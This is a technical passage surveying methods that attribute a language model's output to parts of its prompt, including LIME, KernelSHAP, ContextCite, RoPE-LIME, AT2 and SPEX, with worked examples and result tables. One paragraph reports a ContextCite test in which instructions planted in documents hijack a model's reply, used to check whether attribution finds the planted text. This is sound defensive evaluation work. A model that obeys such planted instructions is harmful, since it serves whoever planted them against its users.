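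How many calls the descent saves depends on the scoring method. For an article with 40 sentences of five phrases each, leave-one-out on every phrase needs 200 calls. Testing the 40 sentences and then the 15 phrases of the top three needs 55, since the sentence scores can be reused. But with C-LIME on the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues set the number of random deletions equal to the number of phrases in the whole article. Adding the sentence round brings the total to 240 calls, more than testing every phrase once. In that setting, the descent uses the calls to measure fewer units repeatedly.

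### How MExGen performed

To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units one by one until 20 percent of the tokens were gone, and recorded how far the output moved from the original. The table gives the area under the curve of this change as tokens are deleted. A larger area means the method found influential text sooner. For DistilBART and Flan-T5, they measured the change using the log-probability of the original output. For the other models, which they could access only through a text interface, they used a separate summarization model to compare the new output with the original. PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP library, divides the text into spans of tokens and gives all tokens in a span the same score. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarize.

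| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | MExGen, leave-one-out | MExGen, L-SHAP | MExGen, C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3 8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3 8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
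| SQuAD, Flan-T5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3 8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight cases, although PartitionSHAP had at least as many calls. Leave-one-out did almost as well as deleting several units at once, which improved the result by at most 2.5 points, on SQuAD with Flan-T5, and by 0.3 points or less for Llama-3 on news articles. Most of the lead over PartitionSHAP must therefore come from something the three versions of MExGen share, most likely the choice of units. All three also skip the phrases of low-scoring sentences, so we can't tell from the table how much this worsens the result.

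MExGen also found influential text better than the models did when they were asked to rank the parts of the article by importance. For Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, MExGen with access to log-probabilities scored 18.9 on XSUM, against 9.5 for the model's own ranking. The gap was smaller for the much larger DeepSeek-V3, where MExGen used only the text output and scored 12.7 against 10.5 on XSUM and 14.1 against 13.5 on CNN/DM.

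In an online survey, 88 people who work with language models at a large technology company compared explanations of DistilBART's summaries, drawn from a pool of ten articles. They judged C-LIME to explain the summary better than L-SHAP, a significant difference ($p = 0.011$), although the two had performed almost identically in the automated test. They also preferred scores based on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, to scores based on log-probability, by 57 percent to 35, even though log-probability had performed better across the automated measures.

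Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this as a sign that access to text alone may sometimes be enough. They also caution that the survey measured how people perceive an explanation, which may not match how faithful it is to the model. People who cannot see inside the model can judge only whether the highlighted passages look like a sensible basis for the summary, and a text-similarity measure may favour such passages. The earlier version by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), also titled *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, reports that survey participants showed no significant preference between explanations that stopped at whole sentences and those that went down to phrases, so the first round of the descent may be enough for readers like these.

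## Masking random subsets of words and fitting a simple model

Grouping similar or neighbouring words requires guessing which words belong together. Random masking avoids this by removing many randomly chosen sets of words and using regression to estimate how much each word contributed. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw $m$ random masks, each of which keeps some set $S$ of the $n$ words and removes the rest.
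2. Run the model once per mask and record the output $v(S)$.
3. Fit the additive function $g(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$ to the outputs, choosing the coefficients that minimize $\sum_S \pi(S)\,(v(S) - g(S))^2$, where $\pi(S)$ is the weight of each mask.
4. Take $\beta_i$ as the score of word $i$.

The function $g$ is a surrogate, a simple model of how the language model responds to changes in this one prompt. LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite follow these steps, but they differ in how they draw and weight the masks and how they restrict the coefficients.

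### Why one call informs every score

Suppose each mask keeps each word with probability one half. With enough masks, $\beta_i$ is the average output with word $i$ kept minus the average output with it removed. With 100 masks, each average uses about 50 outputs. The same 100 outputs can be split differently to make this comparison for every other word, whereas a separate comparison of this size for each of 30 words would take 3,000 calls. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes the same advantage in KernelSHAP, where every sampled output helps to estimate all the scores.

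The other words vary from mask to mask, which adds noise to each comparison. But this variation lets the method detect redundancy, because a word's substitute is missing in about half the masks.

### What an additive fit recovers and what it loses

In the invented example of the doctor and the patient, the log-probability of the reply was −10 with both words, −11 with either one and −30 with neither. Fitting an additive function to these four outputs, with equal weights, gives

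$$g = -25.5 + 10\,z_{\text{doctor}} + 10\,z_{\text{patient}},$$

where $z$ is 1 if the mask keeps the word and 0 if not. Each word scores 10, compared with 1 under leave-one-out, so the fit restores the credit that redundancy had hidden.

But the fit misses all four outputs by 4.5. It predicts −5.5 with both words, −15.5 with one and −25.5 with neither, and explains about 71 percent of the outputs' variance. Each error is a quarter the size of the interaction, which is −18, and no other coefficients give a smaller total squared error. The fit also implies that deleting "doctor" alone would lower the log-probability by 10, when it would lower it by 1.

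With equal weights, a word's score is its average effect over all sets of the other words, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. The scores do not show how much that effect varied. Each word also scores 10 in the two companion examples, the first where the words had separate effects and the second where the reply needed both. The fit explains all of the variance in the first and 67 percent in the second. A poor fit is therefore evidence that words interact, but in a long prompt it does not identify which ones.

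### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for classifiers. They wanted an explanation that holds close to the original text, since a complicated model may behave almost linearly there even if it does not elsewhere. LIME therefore gives more weight to masks that remove few words. It minimizes

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\,\bigl(v(S) - g(S)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(S) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(S)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

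where $D$ is the distance between the masked text and the original, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated explanations. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, which equals $1 - \sqrt{k/n}$ when $k$ of $n$ different words remain. With $\sigma = 0.25$, for example, a mask that keeps 90 percent of the words has a weight of 0.96, one that keeps half has 0.25 and one that keeps a quarter has 0.02.

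The penalty $\Omega$ allows at most $K$ words to have a score. LIME first picks the $K$ words with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. The default software does something slightly different, according to Lopardo and colleagues. It uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. To draw a mask, it picks the number of different words to remove, with every number equally likely, then picks the words and replaces all their occurrences with a placeholder. With many masks and a large $\sigma$, the score of word $j$ approaches

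$$3\left(\mathbb{E}[v \mid j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}[v \mid k \text{ kept}]\right),$$

so a word scores high if the output is higher when that word survives than when an average word does.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. An additive model can easily capture the effect of a misleading word like this because the word has a strong effect on its own.

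The choice of $\sigma$ matters more when words are redundant. If $\sigma$ is very small, masks that remove both "doctor" and "patient" have almost no weight, and the scores fall back to the leave-one-out values of 1 and 1. If $\sigma$ is large, the scores rise towards 10, but they then depend on outputs for prompts with many words removed. Ribeiro and colleagues chose their weighting by judgement, and the method gives no way to determine the right $\sigma$ for a given prompt.

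### KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked which weighting would make the regression return Shapley values, the average effect of adding a word over all orders of adding the words. The answer is to drop the penalty $\Omega$ and use

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the full prompt and the empty one, so the fit has to match both exactly. In practice, this means setting $\beta_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and requiring the scores to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that other weightings give other recognizable sets of scores, so the weights determine what the scores mean.

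The next table shows how three weightings change the fit to the doctor example.

| Words kept | Model's output | Fit with equal weights | Fit with KernelSHAP's weights | LIME with a very small $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | −10 | −5.5 | −10 | −10 |
| one | −11 | −15.5 | −20 | −11 |
| neither | −30 | −25.5 | −30 | −12 |
| *Score of each word* | | *10* | *10* | *1* |

KernelSHAP matches the output when both words are present and when both are deleted, but it is off by 9 when only one is present. LIME with a small $\sigma$ predicts the effect of deleting one word exactly, but it is off by 18 for deleting both. An additive function has too few coefficients to match all four outputs, so the weighting only determines how the error is distributed among them.

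In a longer prompt, KernelSHAP gives the most weight to masks that keep very few words or nearly all of them. With 30 words, masks that keep one word or all but one carry 26 percent of the finite weight, while masks that keep exactly 15 carry less than 2 percent. If each word is instead kept with probability one half, 14 percent of masks keep exactly 15 words, and masks that keep one word or all but one almost never occur. KernelSHAP therefore relies on the same nearly empty prompts as the exact Shapley value.

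*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) stresses that the regression gives exact Shapley values only if it includes all $2^n$ subsets. Lundberg and Lee found in simulations, however, that it can come close with far fewer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that later work has explicitly described the bias and variance of the sampled version.

The older way to estimate Shapley values is to average over randomly sampled orders. For 30 words, one order takes 29 calls besides those for the full and empty prompts, and yields one measurement per word. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports much more accurate estimates from regression than from averaging over orders. The tests used two decision trees, one that depended on 10 features and one that depended on 3 out of 100. Decision trees are much simpler than language models, and the doctor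 example below gives a more mixed result.

### ContextCite: fewer masks than sentences

Ordinary regression needs at least $n + 1$ masks, because there are $n$ scores and a constant to determine. That is no cheaper than leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, get by with fewer masks by assuming that a statement in the model's reply depends on only a few parts of the prompt. They mostly score whole sentences, and each mask keeps each sentence with probability one half. If $p_a$ is the probability of the statement under mask $S_a$, ContextCite chooses the coefficients that minimize

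$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\left(\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} - \beta_0 - \sum_{i \in S_a}\beta_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|.$$

The first part is ordinary regression on the log-odds, which suit a linear fit better than probabilities because they are not confined between 0 and 1. For a long reply, whose probability is tiny, log-odds and log-probability are almost the same. The second part is the LASSO penalty, with $\lambda = 0.01$, which favours setting most scores to exactly zero.

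In one example, ContextCite used 32 masks to attribute the answer to a question about the weather in Antarctica, given a context of 98 sentences. Infinitely many combinations of 98 scores fit 32 outputs perfectly. The penalty picks one with small scores, most of them zero, which is a good choice if few sentences matter. Two sentences mattered in this example, and removing both had an effect roughly equal to the sum of their separate effects.

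Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a statistical theorem showing that the number of masks needed grows in proportion to $k \log n$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $n$ is the total number of sentences. Going from 100 sentences to 200 raises the number of masks by only about 15 percent, while doubling the number of relevant sentences doubles it. The theorem leaves out a constant, so it does not establish that 32 masks are enough. It also applies only to a model that is close to linear.

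To check the sparsity assumption, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and counted the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. They found few such sentences, even in long contexts. But a leave-one-out test like this counts redundant sentences as irrelevant.

### How ContextCite performed

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity on news summaries and two question-answering datasets. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in log-probability. They also applied random masks and checked how well the remaining sentences' summed scores predicted the ranking of the outputs. ContextCite with 32 masks consistently matched or beat the other methods, and more masks could improve it further. The sentences it identified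 were also more influential than those KernelSHAP identified, especially with few masks.

The number of calls this saves depends on how many sentences the text has. The news articles had 32 sentences on average, so 32 masks required about as many calls as leave-one-out. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, one of the question-answering datasets, averaged 166, so ContextCite needed about a fifth as many calls as leave-one-out. The same calls can be used for every statement in the reply, because the model computes a probability for each token.

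Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer was known. They planted instructions in documents to hijack the model's reply, and checked whether ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks on the smaller Phi-3-mini, and in 85 percent of a similarly small set of automatically generated ones. These results are good, but the sparsity assumption fits best when a single instruction takes over the reply, as it did here.

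For individual words, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its scores predicted the outputs under random masks less well than they did for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement may depend on many words, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do. In one example, Llama-3-8B correctly wrote that the third quarter of a football game was scoreless. The highest score, 14.1, fell within the phrase "After a scoreless third quarter", and the next, 7.09, within "After a scoreless first quarter". The second phrase is about the wrong quarter, but it may make "scoreless" more likely when the mask removes the first phrase.

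Scoring one statement at a time can also hide a dependence on the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example reply "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place whichever parts of the prompt are masked. Every part of the prompt may therefore score near zero for the man's age, even though the model got his birth year from the prompt.

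### When the same information occurs many times

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear fit to fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the reply then changes only if all of them are missing. How badly it fails depends on the number of copies. Suppose a prompt makes the same request in several places, and the log-probability falls by 20 if every copy is removed but doesn't change if any copy remains. The table shows the score of each copy. The last column shows the probability that none of 32 random masks removes every copy, if each copy stays with probability one half.

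| Copies of the request | Leave-one-out | Equal weights, all masks | Shapley value | Chance that 32 masks miss the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 6.7 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 4 | 36% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 2 | 97% |

Random masking works well with two copies and tolerably with three. With five, each copy's score is small, and in about a third of attempts none of the masks reveals any effect. The Shapley value divides the full 20 among any number of copies because it gives so much weight to nearly empty prompts. KernelSHAP would therefore do better here, if the outputs for such prompts are meaningful.

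Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few masks to test whether the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on them. This test would reveal the poor fit in the doctor example, but it would miss the problem in the example with ten copies. Nearly all the held-back masks would leave at least one copy in place, and the surrogate would correctly predict no change in the output.

### How much the scores vary between draws

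Repeating the procedure with new random masks gives somewhat different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME explanations have sources of uncertainty that people should not overlook. Lopardo and colleagues ran LIME five times on the same 99-token review, and the results agreed well with their formula for the scores when there are many masks. But LIME's original example used 5,000 masks, which would take 83 minutes for a language model at one call per second.

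If the words did not interact and the model's output had no randomness of its own, $n + 1$ suitably chosen masks would give exact scores, and drawing new ones would change nothing. Interactions act as noise because the additive function cannot represent them. With each word kept half of the time, the standard error of a score is roughly

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{m - n - 1}},$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the surrogate's error. Take a 30-word prompt in which "doctor" and "patient" are redundant as before and all the other words have separate effects. The error is then 4.5 for every mask, and the standard error is about 2.1 with 50 masks, 1.1 with 100 and 0.5 with 400.

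These figures apply to every word, even those that do not interact with other words. If removing "his" always lowers the log-probability by 2, its score from 50 masks is 2 give or take 2.1, so it could easily look irrelevant or seem twice as important as it is. "Doctor" and "patient" would still stand out, with scores of 10. Fifty masks may be enough to find the two or three most important words but not to rank the rest. This may partly explain why SHAP did poorly in Kou and colleagues' study of programmers, which used 50 perturbed prompts for descriptions of about 30 words.

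Averaging over random orders distributes the noise differently among the words. In each order, "doctor" gets either 19 or 1, depending on whether it comes before "patient". Ten orders take about 290 calls and give a standard error of 2.8 for "doctor", five times what regression would give with the same number of calls. But "his" gets exactly 2 in every order, so its estimate has no noise. Regression is better for words that interact and worse for words that don't, so it is hard to call either method more efficient.

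The number of masks needed depends on how many words matter, how strongly they interact and how small an effect one wants to detect. If the interface returns only sampled text, the randomness of the answers adds to the error. The practical test is to score the prompt twice with independent sets of masks and trust only the part of the ranking that stays the same, although this can't reveal a redundancy that both sets missed.

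### RoPE-LIME: moving the calls to a smaller model

Calling a commercial model 32 or more times per prompt can be expensive, and the model may not return the probability of a fixed reply at all. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) calls the commercial model, GPT-4o-mini in the experiments, only once, to generate the reply. A smaller open model, Qwen-8B, then computes how likely that reply is given each masked prompt. RoPE-LIME's predecessor, gSMILE, has the commercial model generate a new reply to every perturbed prompt, and used 60 perturbations per question.

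The rest of the method is a variant of LIME. Picov and Goru measure how much the open model's output under each mask differs from its output for the full prompt, and fit a weighted linear function to these differences. They call this measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, but their formula applies it to two single numbers, the negative log-probabilities of the reply. It is therefore unclear what they computed. The final scores are the absolute values of the coefficients, rescaled to add up to 1, so they don't show whether a word supports the reply or works against it.

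The weight of a mask is $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the masked prompt and the full one and $\sigma$ is the median of these distances. A mask at the median distance has a weight of 0.37. For $d$, Picov and Goru use the relaxed word mover's distance, which measures how far the vectors of one text must move to reach the nearest vectors of the other. They compute it on vectors that contain rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its vector. To represent a sentence by a single vector, they average the lengths and angles of these pairs separately.

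Picov and Goru expect this distance to be stable when masking shifts the positions of words. The distance stays the same if both texts shift together, but deleting a sentence shifts only the words after it, and only in the masked prompt. They do not test the new distance against LIME's cosine distance, so their results do not show whether it helps.

Their sampling scheme, Sparse-K, sets the number of masks to $c \log k$, where $k$ controls how many sentences are active in each mask and $c$ scales the total. They describe this as logarithmic in the number of sentences $M$, but $c$ depends on $M$. In four of the five groups of prompts they tested, the best setting was $c = M$, which makes the number of masks grow slightly faster than $M$. In three groups, the best $k$ was larger than the number of sentences in the prompt, so $k$ can't literally be the number of sentences kept.

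The table shows results on 418 questions from HotpotQA. F1 measures the overlap between the highest-scoring sentences and those that annotators marked as necessary for the answer. The numbers of masks come from the formula, assuming natural logarithms and using the number of sentences that Picov and Goru list for each group.

| Sentences in the prompt | Questions | Masks, leave-one-out | Masks, Sparse-K (calculated) | F1, leave-one-out | F1, Sparse-K |
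|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 3 | 3 | 0.848 | 0.927 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 5 | 7 | 0.476 | 0.652 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 8 | 19 | 0.302 | 0.546 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 11 | 21 | 0.272 | 0.455 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 13 | 35 | 0.298 | 0.694 |

Sparse-K scores higher than leave-one-out in every group, but for prompts of six or more sentences it uses roughly two to three times as many masks. Picov and Goru also tried up to 18 settings per group and report the best one's score on the same questions they used to choose it. In the smallest group, the second-best setting reached only 0.476, so Sparse-K's 0.694 is probably partly due to luck. Leave-one-out was also a weak baseline, since for prompts of 4 to 11 sentences it ranked a necessary sentence above an unnecessary one no more often than chance.

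On 50 short general-knowledge questions with 60 masks each, RoPE-LIME reached an F1 of 0.508 against hand-labelled important words, and gSMILE reached 0.368. RoPE-LIME needed 50 calls to GPT-4o-mini, while gSMILE needed at least 3,000.

The saving is real, but RoPE-LIME's scores show which words make GPT-4o-mini's reply likely under Qwen-8B, and GPT-4o-mini may rely on different words. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that models often agree on an answer while depending on different parts of the prompt. Comparing the scores with human labels cannot show whether they apply to GPT-4o-mini, since two models can both match the labels moderately well and still differ from each other. A better test would be to perturb a sample of GPT-4o-mini's prompts and check whether RoPE-LIME's scores predict how its replies change.

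### Learning from masks how to read attention weights

An open model allows a different saving. The surrogates so far hold for a single prompt, so every new prompt needs new masks. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues train one surrogate that works across prompts. Their method, AT2, computes the score of word $i$ from the attention weights the model produces when it reads the unchanged prompt and reply:

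$$\phi_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, A_h(i).$$

Here $A_h(i)$ is the attention weight that head $h$ puts on word $i$, averaged over the tokens of the reply, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient for that head. A head whose weights are unrelated to the effects of removing words gets a coefficient near zero.

To collect training data, Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew 32 random masks for each of 2,000 example prompts. Each mask hid each token from the attention step with probability one half, and they recorded the log-odds of the reply under each mask, which took 64,000 runs of the model. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these log-odds and the summed scores of the remaining tokens. Scoring a new prompt afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights.

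Training AT2 reduces the total number of runs only if it is used on many prompts. Including training, AT2 needs fewer runs than fitting a new surrogate for each prompt after about 2,030 prompts if each surrogate uses 32 masks, or after about 250 prompts if each uses 256. Each model needs its own coefficients, but they can be reused across tasks. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences.

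AT2 performed about as well as per-prompt regression with many masks, both on Llama-3.1-8B and on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averages of attention weights did poorly. It also worked on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, for finding which intermediate thoughts the final answer depended on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then used AT2's scores to pick the most relevant passages of HotpotQA prompts and had the model answer again from those alone. This improved the answers more than using scores from 32 masks did.

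This is consistent with the earlier finding that raw attention weights are poor guides to a word's effect, because AT2 learns its coefficients from measured effects. But its final scores are still additive, and it learns to approximate what random masking would have found on average, so it has the same limits as an additive fit.

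## Recovering interactions between words from joint masks

A poor additive fit suggests that words interact but doesn't show which ones, and a long prompt has too many sets of words to give each its own coefficient. In SPEX (Spectral Explainer), Kang and colleagues avoid listing the sets by assuming that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero and designing masks to reveal the few that are not. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds an assumption about which coefficients are large and needs fewer calls to the model.

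### The Fourier transform of a value function

Both methods describe $v$ by its Fourier transform, which has one coefficient $F(T)$ for each set of words $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

The coefficient for $T$ is added when calculating the output if the mask keeps an even number of the words in $T$, and subtracted if it keeps an odd number.

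The words "never fails" in the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" serve as an example. The following classifier scores are invented, and a positive score means a favourable review.

| Words kept | Score | Set $T$ | Coefficient $F(T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | empty set | −0.5 |
| "never" | −1 | "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −3 | "fails" | 0 |
| both | 2 | "never" and "fails" | 1.5 |

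The pair's coefficient is $(0 + 1 + 3 + 2)/4 = 1.5$. To recover the score with both words, we reverse the signs of the two single-word coefficients and add all four coefficients, which gives $-0.5 + 1 - 0 + 1.5 = 2$.

The coefficient of a single word is minus half its average effect. Adding "never" raises the score by 2 on average, while adding "fails" raises it by 3 when "never" is present and lowers it by 3 when it is absent. An additive fit would therefore give "fails" a coefficient of zero, although deleting it from the full sentence lowers the score by 3. The square of each coefficient, except the constant, is the variance it accounts for. The pair accounts for $2.25/3.25$, or 69 percent, of the total variance, so an additive function can explain only the other 31 percent.

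A pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction between the two words, averaged over all choices of the other words. Here the interaction is 6. In the doctor and patient example it was −18, so the coefficient was −4.5. The additive fit also missed each output by 4.5. A negative pair coefficient therefore indicates redundancy.

The coefficients also determine the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \text{ odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

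Sets with an even number of words do not appear in this formula. This is why the Shapley values were the same whether either "doctor" or "patient" was enough alone, both were needed, or each had a separate effect. The three cases differ only in the constant and the coefficient of the pair. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on the absence of even-sized sets.

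An earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers used the Möbius transform, which also describes $v$ with one number per set. Kang and colleagues report that the algorithm failed in practice because the transform amplifies noise. The Möbius number for a set of five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors, its error is about 5.7 times that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages all the outputs, so its error is smaller.

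### Sparsity and low degree

SPEX assumes that the coefficients are sparse, meaning that only a few are large, and of low degree, meaning that the large ones belong to small sets of words. If the other words in the sentence have little effect, "never fails" satisfies both assumptions, since at most three of the sentence's 64 coefficients are large.

The main evidence is that surrogates with few coefficients predict a model's outputs fairly well. For film reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX returned 114 coefficients on average, which explained 82 percent of the variance in the classifier's outputs under new random masks. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it returned 82 coefficients, which explained 71 percent. The low counts alone are weak evidence, because SPEX may have missed some coefficients. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of a much longer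 list. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which examines how fine-tuning changes interactions, also reports that the vast majority of interactions are close to zero.

The evidence for low degree is more mixed. Kang and colleagues say that the sets they find mostly have fewer than five words. But Fumagalli and colleagues, three of whom also worked on SPEX, found that interactions among five or more inputs remain "highly active" in deep networks. They tested a competing method that treats these interactions as zero. It did very well on models made of decision trees, but on a text classifier with 14 tokens its average squared error was about 35 times that of their own method. The two findings may be compatible, because many small coefficients can add up to a noticeable error in a Shapley value even if a surrogate predicts most of the variance without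 them.

Heavy repetition violates both assumptions. In the earlier example of a repeated request, the log-probability falls by 20 only if all $k$ copies are missing. Every set of copies, including the empty set, then has the same coefficient, $-20/2^k$. Two copies give four coefficients of −5, which SPEX can handle. Ten copies give 1,024 coefficients of about −0.02, many of them for sets of five or more copies, and no small selection of these coefficients describes the effect.

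### How SPEX sorts coefficients into bins

SPEX gives each word a random label of $b$ binary digits and imagines $b$ switches, one per digit. For each setting of the switches there is one mask, which keeps a word if an odd number of the switches marked 1 in its label are on. Take three switches and these labels for the film review sentence:

| Her | acting | never | fails | to | impress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
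| 110 | 011 | 101 | 001 | 111 | 010 |

With only the first switch on, the mask keeps "Her", "never" and "to". The eight settings of the switches give eight of the 64 possible masks.

Applying the Fourier formula to the eight outputs gives eight numbers, which we call bins. Each bin is the sum of the coefficients of eight sets of words. We find a set's bin by adding the labels of its words digit by digit, writing 1 for an odd sum and 0 for an even one. The labels of "never" and "fails" are 101 and 001, so the pair belongs to bin 100.

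If the other four words have no effect, bin 000 contains the constant −0.5, bin 101 contains −1 for "never", bin 100 contains 1.5 for the pair, and the other bins contain zero. Eight outputs are enough to measure all the large coefficients, but we don't yet know which sets they belong to. Bin 100, for example, also holds the coefficients of "Her" with "impress", "acting" with "to", and five other sets.

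In its standard setting, SPEX uses eight switches and therefore 256 bins. For a 100-word prompt, each bin holds the sum of about $2^{92}$ coefficients. The method works only because nearly all of these coefficients are close to zero.

### How SPEX identifies the words

To find which set produced the 1.5 in bin 100, we can reverse one word in all eight masks, keeping it where it was removed and removing it where it was kept. This flips the sign of every coefficient whose set contains the word and leaves the others unchanged. Reversing either "never" or "fails" alone turns the 1.5 into −1.5. Reversing any other word leaves it at 1.5, so the set must consist of "never" and "fails".

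Testing words one at a time would take 100 extra rounds of masks for a 100-word prompt. Reversing groups of words is faster. The sign then changes if the set contains an odd number of words from the group. If each set had only one word, seven groups would be enough for 100 words. We could number the words in binary and make one group for each digit, containing the words with a 1 in that digit. The pattern of sign changes would then give the word's number in binary.

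For sets of several words, SPEX takes its groups from a BCH code, an error-correcting code. About $t \log_2 n$ groups suffice to identify any set of up to $t$ words, and Kang and colleagues use $t = 5$. A standard decoding algorithm identifies the words from the pattern of signs.

The small coefficients in a bin act as noise and can flip some signs. The code guarantees the right answer if the number of wrong signs plus the number of words in the set is at most five. It can therefore correct up to three wrong signs for a pair of words, but none for a set of five. SPEX improves on this by trying other signs for measurements close to zero, whose signs are the least certain.

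### How SPEX separates coefficients that share a bin

Two large coefficients can fall into the same bin, where their signs mix and become hard to interpret. SPEX therefore runs the whole procedure three times, with an independent set of labels each time. With 100 large coefficients and 256 bins, each large coefficient has about a 68 percent chance of being the only one in its bin. The chance that it shares a bin with another large coefficient in all three runs is about 3 percent.

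The remaining collisions are resolved by message passing, which works as follows.

1. For each bin, SPEX tries to decode a set of words from the signs. It rejects the result if the labels of those words do not lead back to the same bin, or if the measurements fit the expected pattern of signs poorly.
2. It estimates the coefficient of each accepted set by correcting the signs and averaging the measurements.
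3. It subtracts the coefficient from the set's bin under each of the three labellings.
4. It tries those bins again, since the subtraction may have left another coefficient on its own, and continues until it finds nothing new.

The resulting surrogate consists of the sets SPEX found and their coefficients. Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis to future work, so there is no proof of how often the method succeeds. They had to heavily modify an earlier sparse Fourier algorithm because the original failed on every problem they tried.

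For short prompts, these methods may be unnecessary. One can list all sets of words up to a certain size and use LASSO to choose the coefficients. A 100-word prompt has 5,051 coefficients for sets of at most two words, which is manageable. Kang and colleagues say that this approach usually predicted outputs better than existing interaction indices.

### What SPEX costs

The number of model calls is roughly the number of labellings times the number of bins times the number of groups. For 100 words this is

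$$3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 100 \approx 25{,}500.$$

The actual number is somewhat higher. BCH codes come in fixed sizes, and the one for prompts of 93 to 215 units has 40 groups. Each labelling also needs its original, unreversed masks. The total is $3 \times 256 \times 41 = 31{,}488$ calls, or nearly nine hours at one call per second. The masks do not depend on earlier results, so with enough hardware they can all run at once.

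A 1,000-word prompt takes 43,008 calls, only 37 percent more than a 100-word prompt. Using four switches reduces the number of calls for 100 words to 1,968, but it leaves only 16 bins per labelling, so large coefficients collide much more often.

### How SPEX performed

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with the classifier DistilBERT on 160 film reviews, and with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 on 100 examples each from the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and DROP. DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting facts in a passage. They masked sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP and the film reviews.

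The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's outputs that a surrogate explained, measured on 10,000 new random masks per text. The additive column gives the better of LIME and a regression with equal weights. The last column gives Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that weights all masks equally, with the largest feasible sets.

| Text | SPEX | Additive | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
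| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
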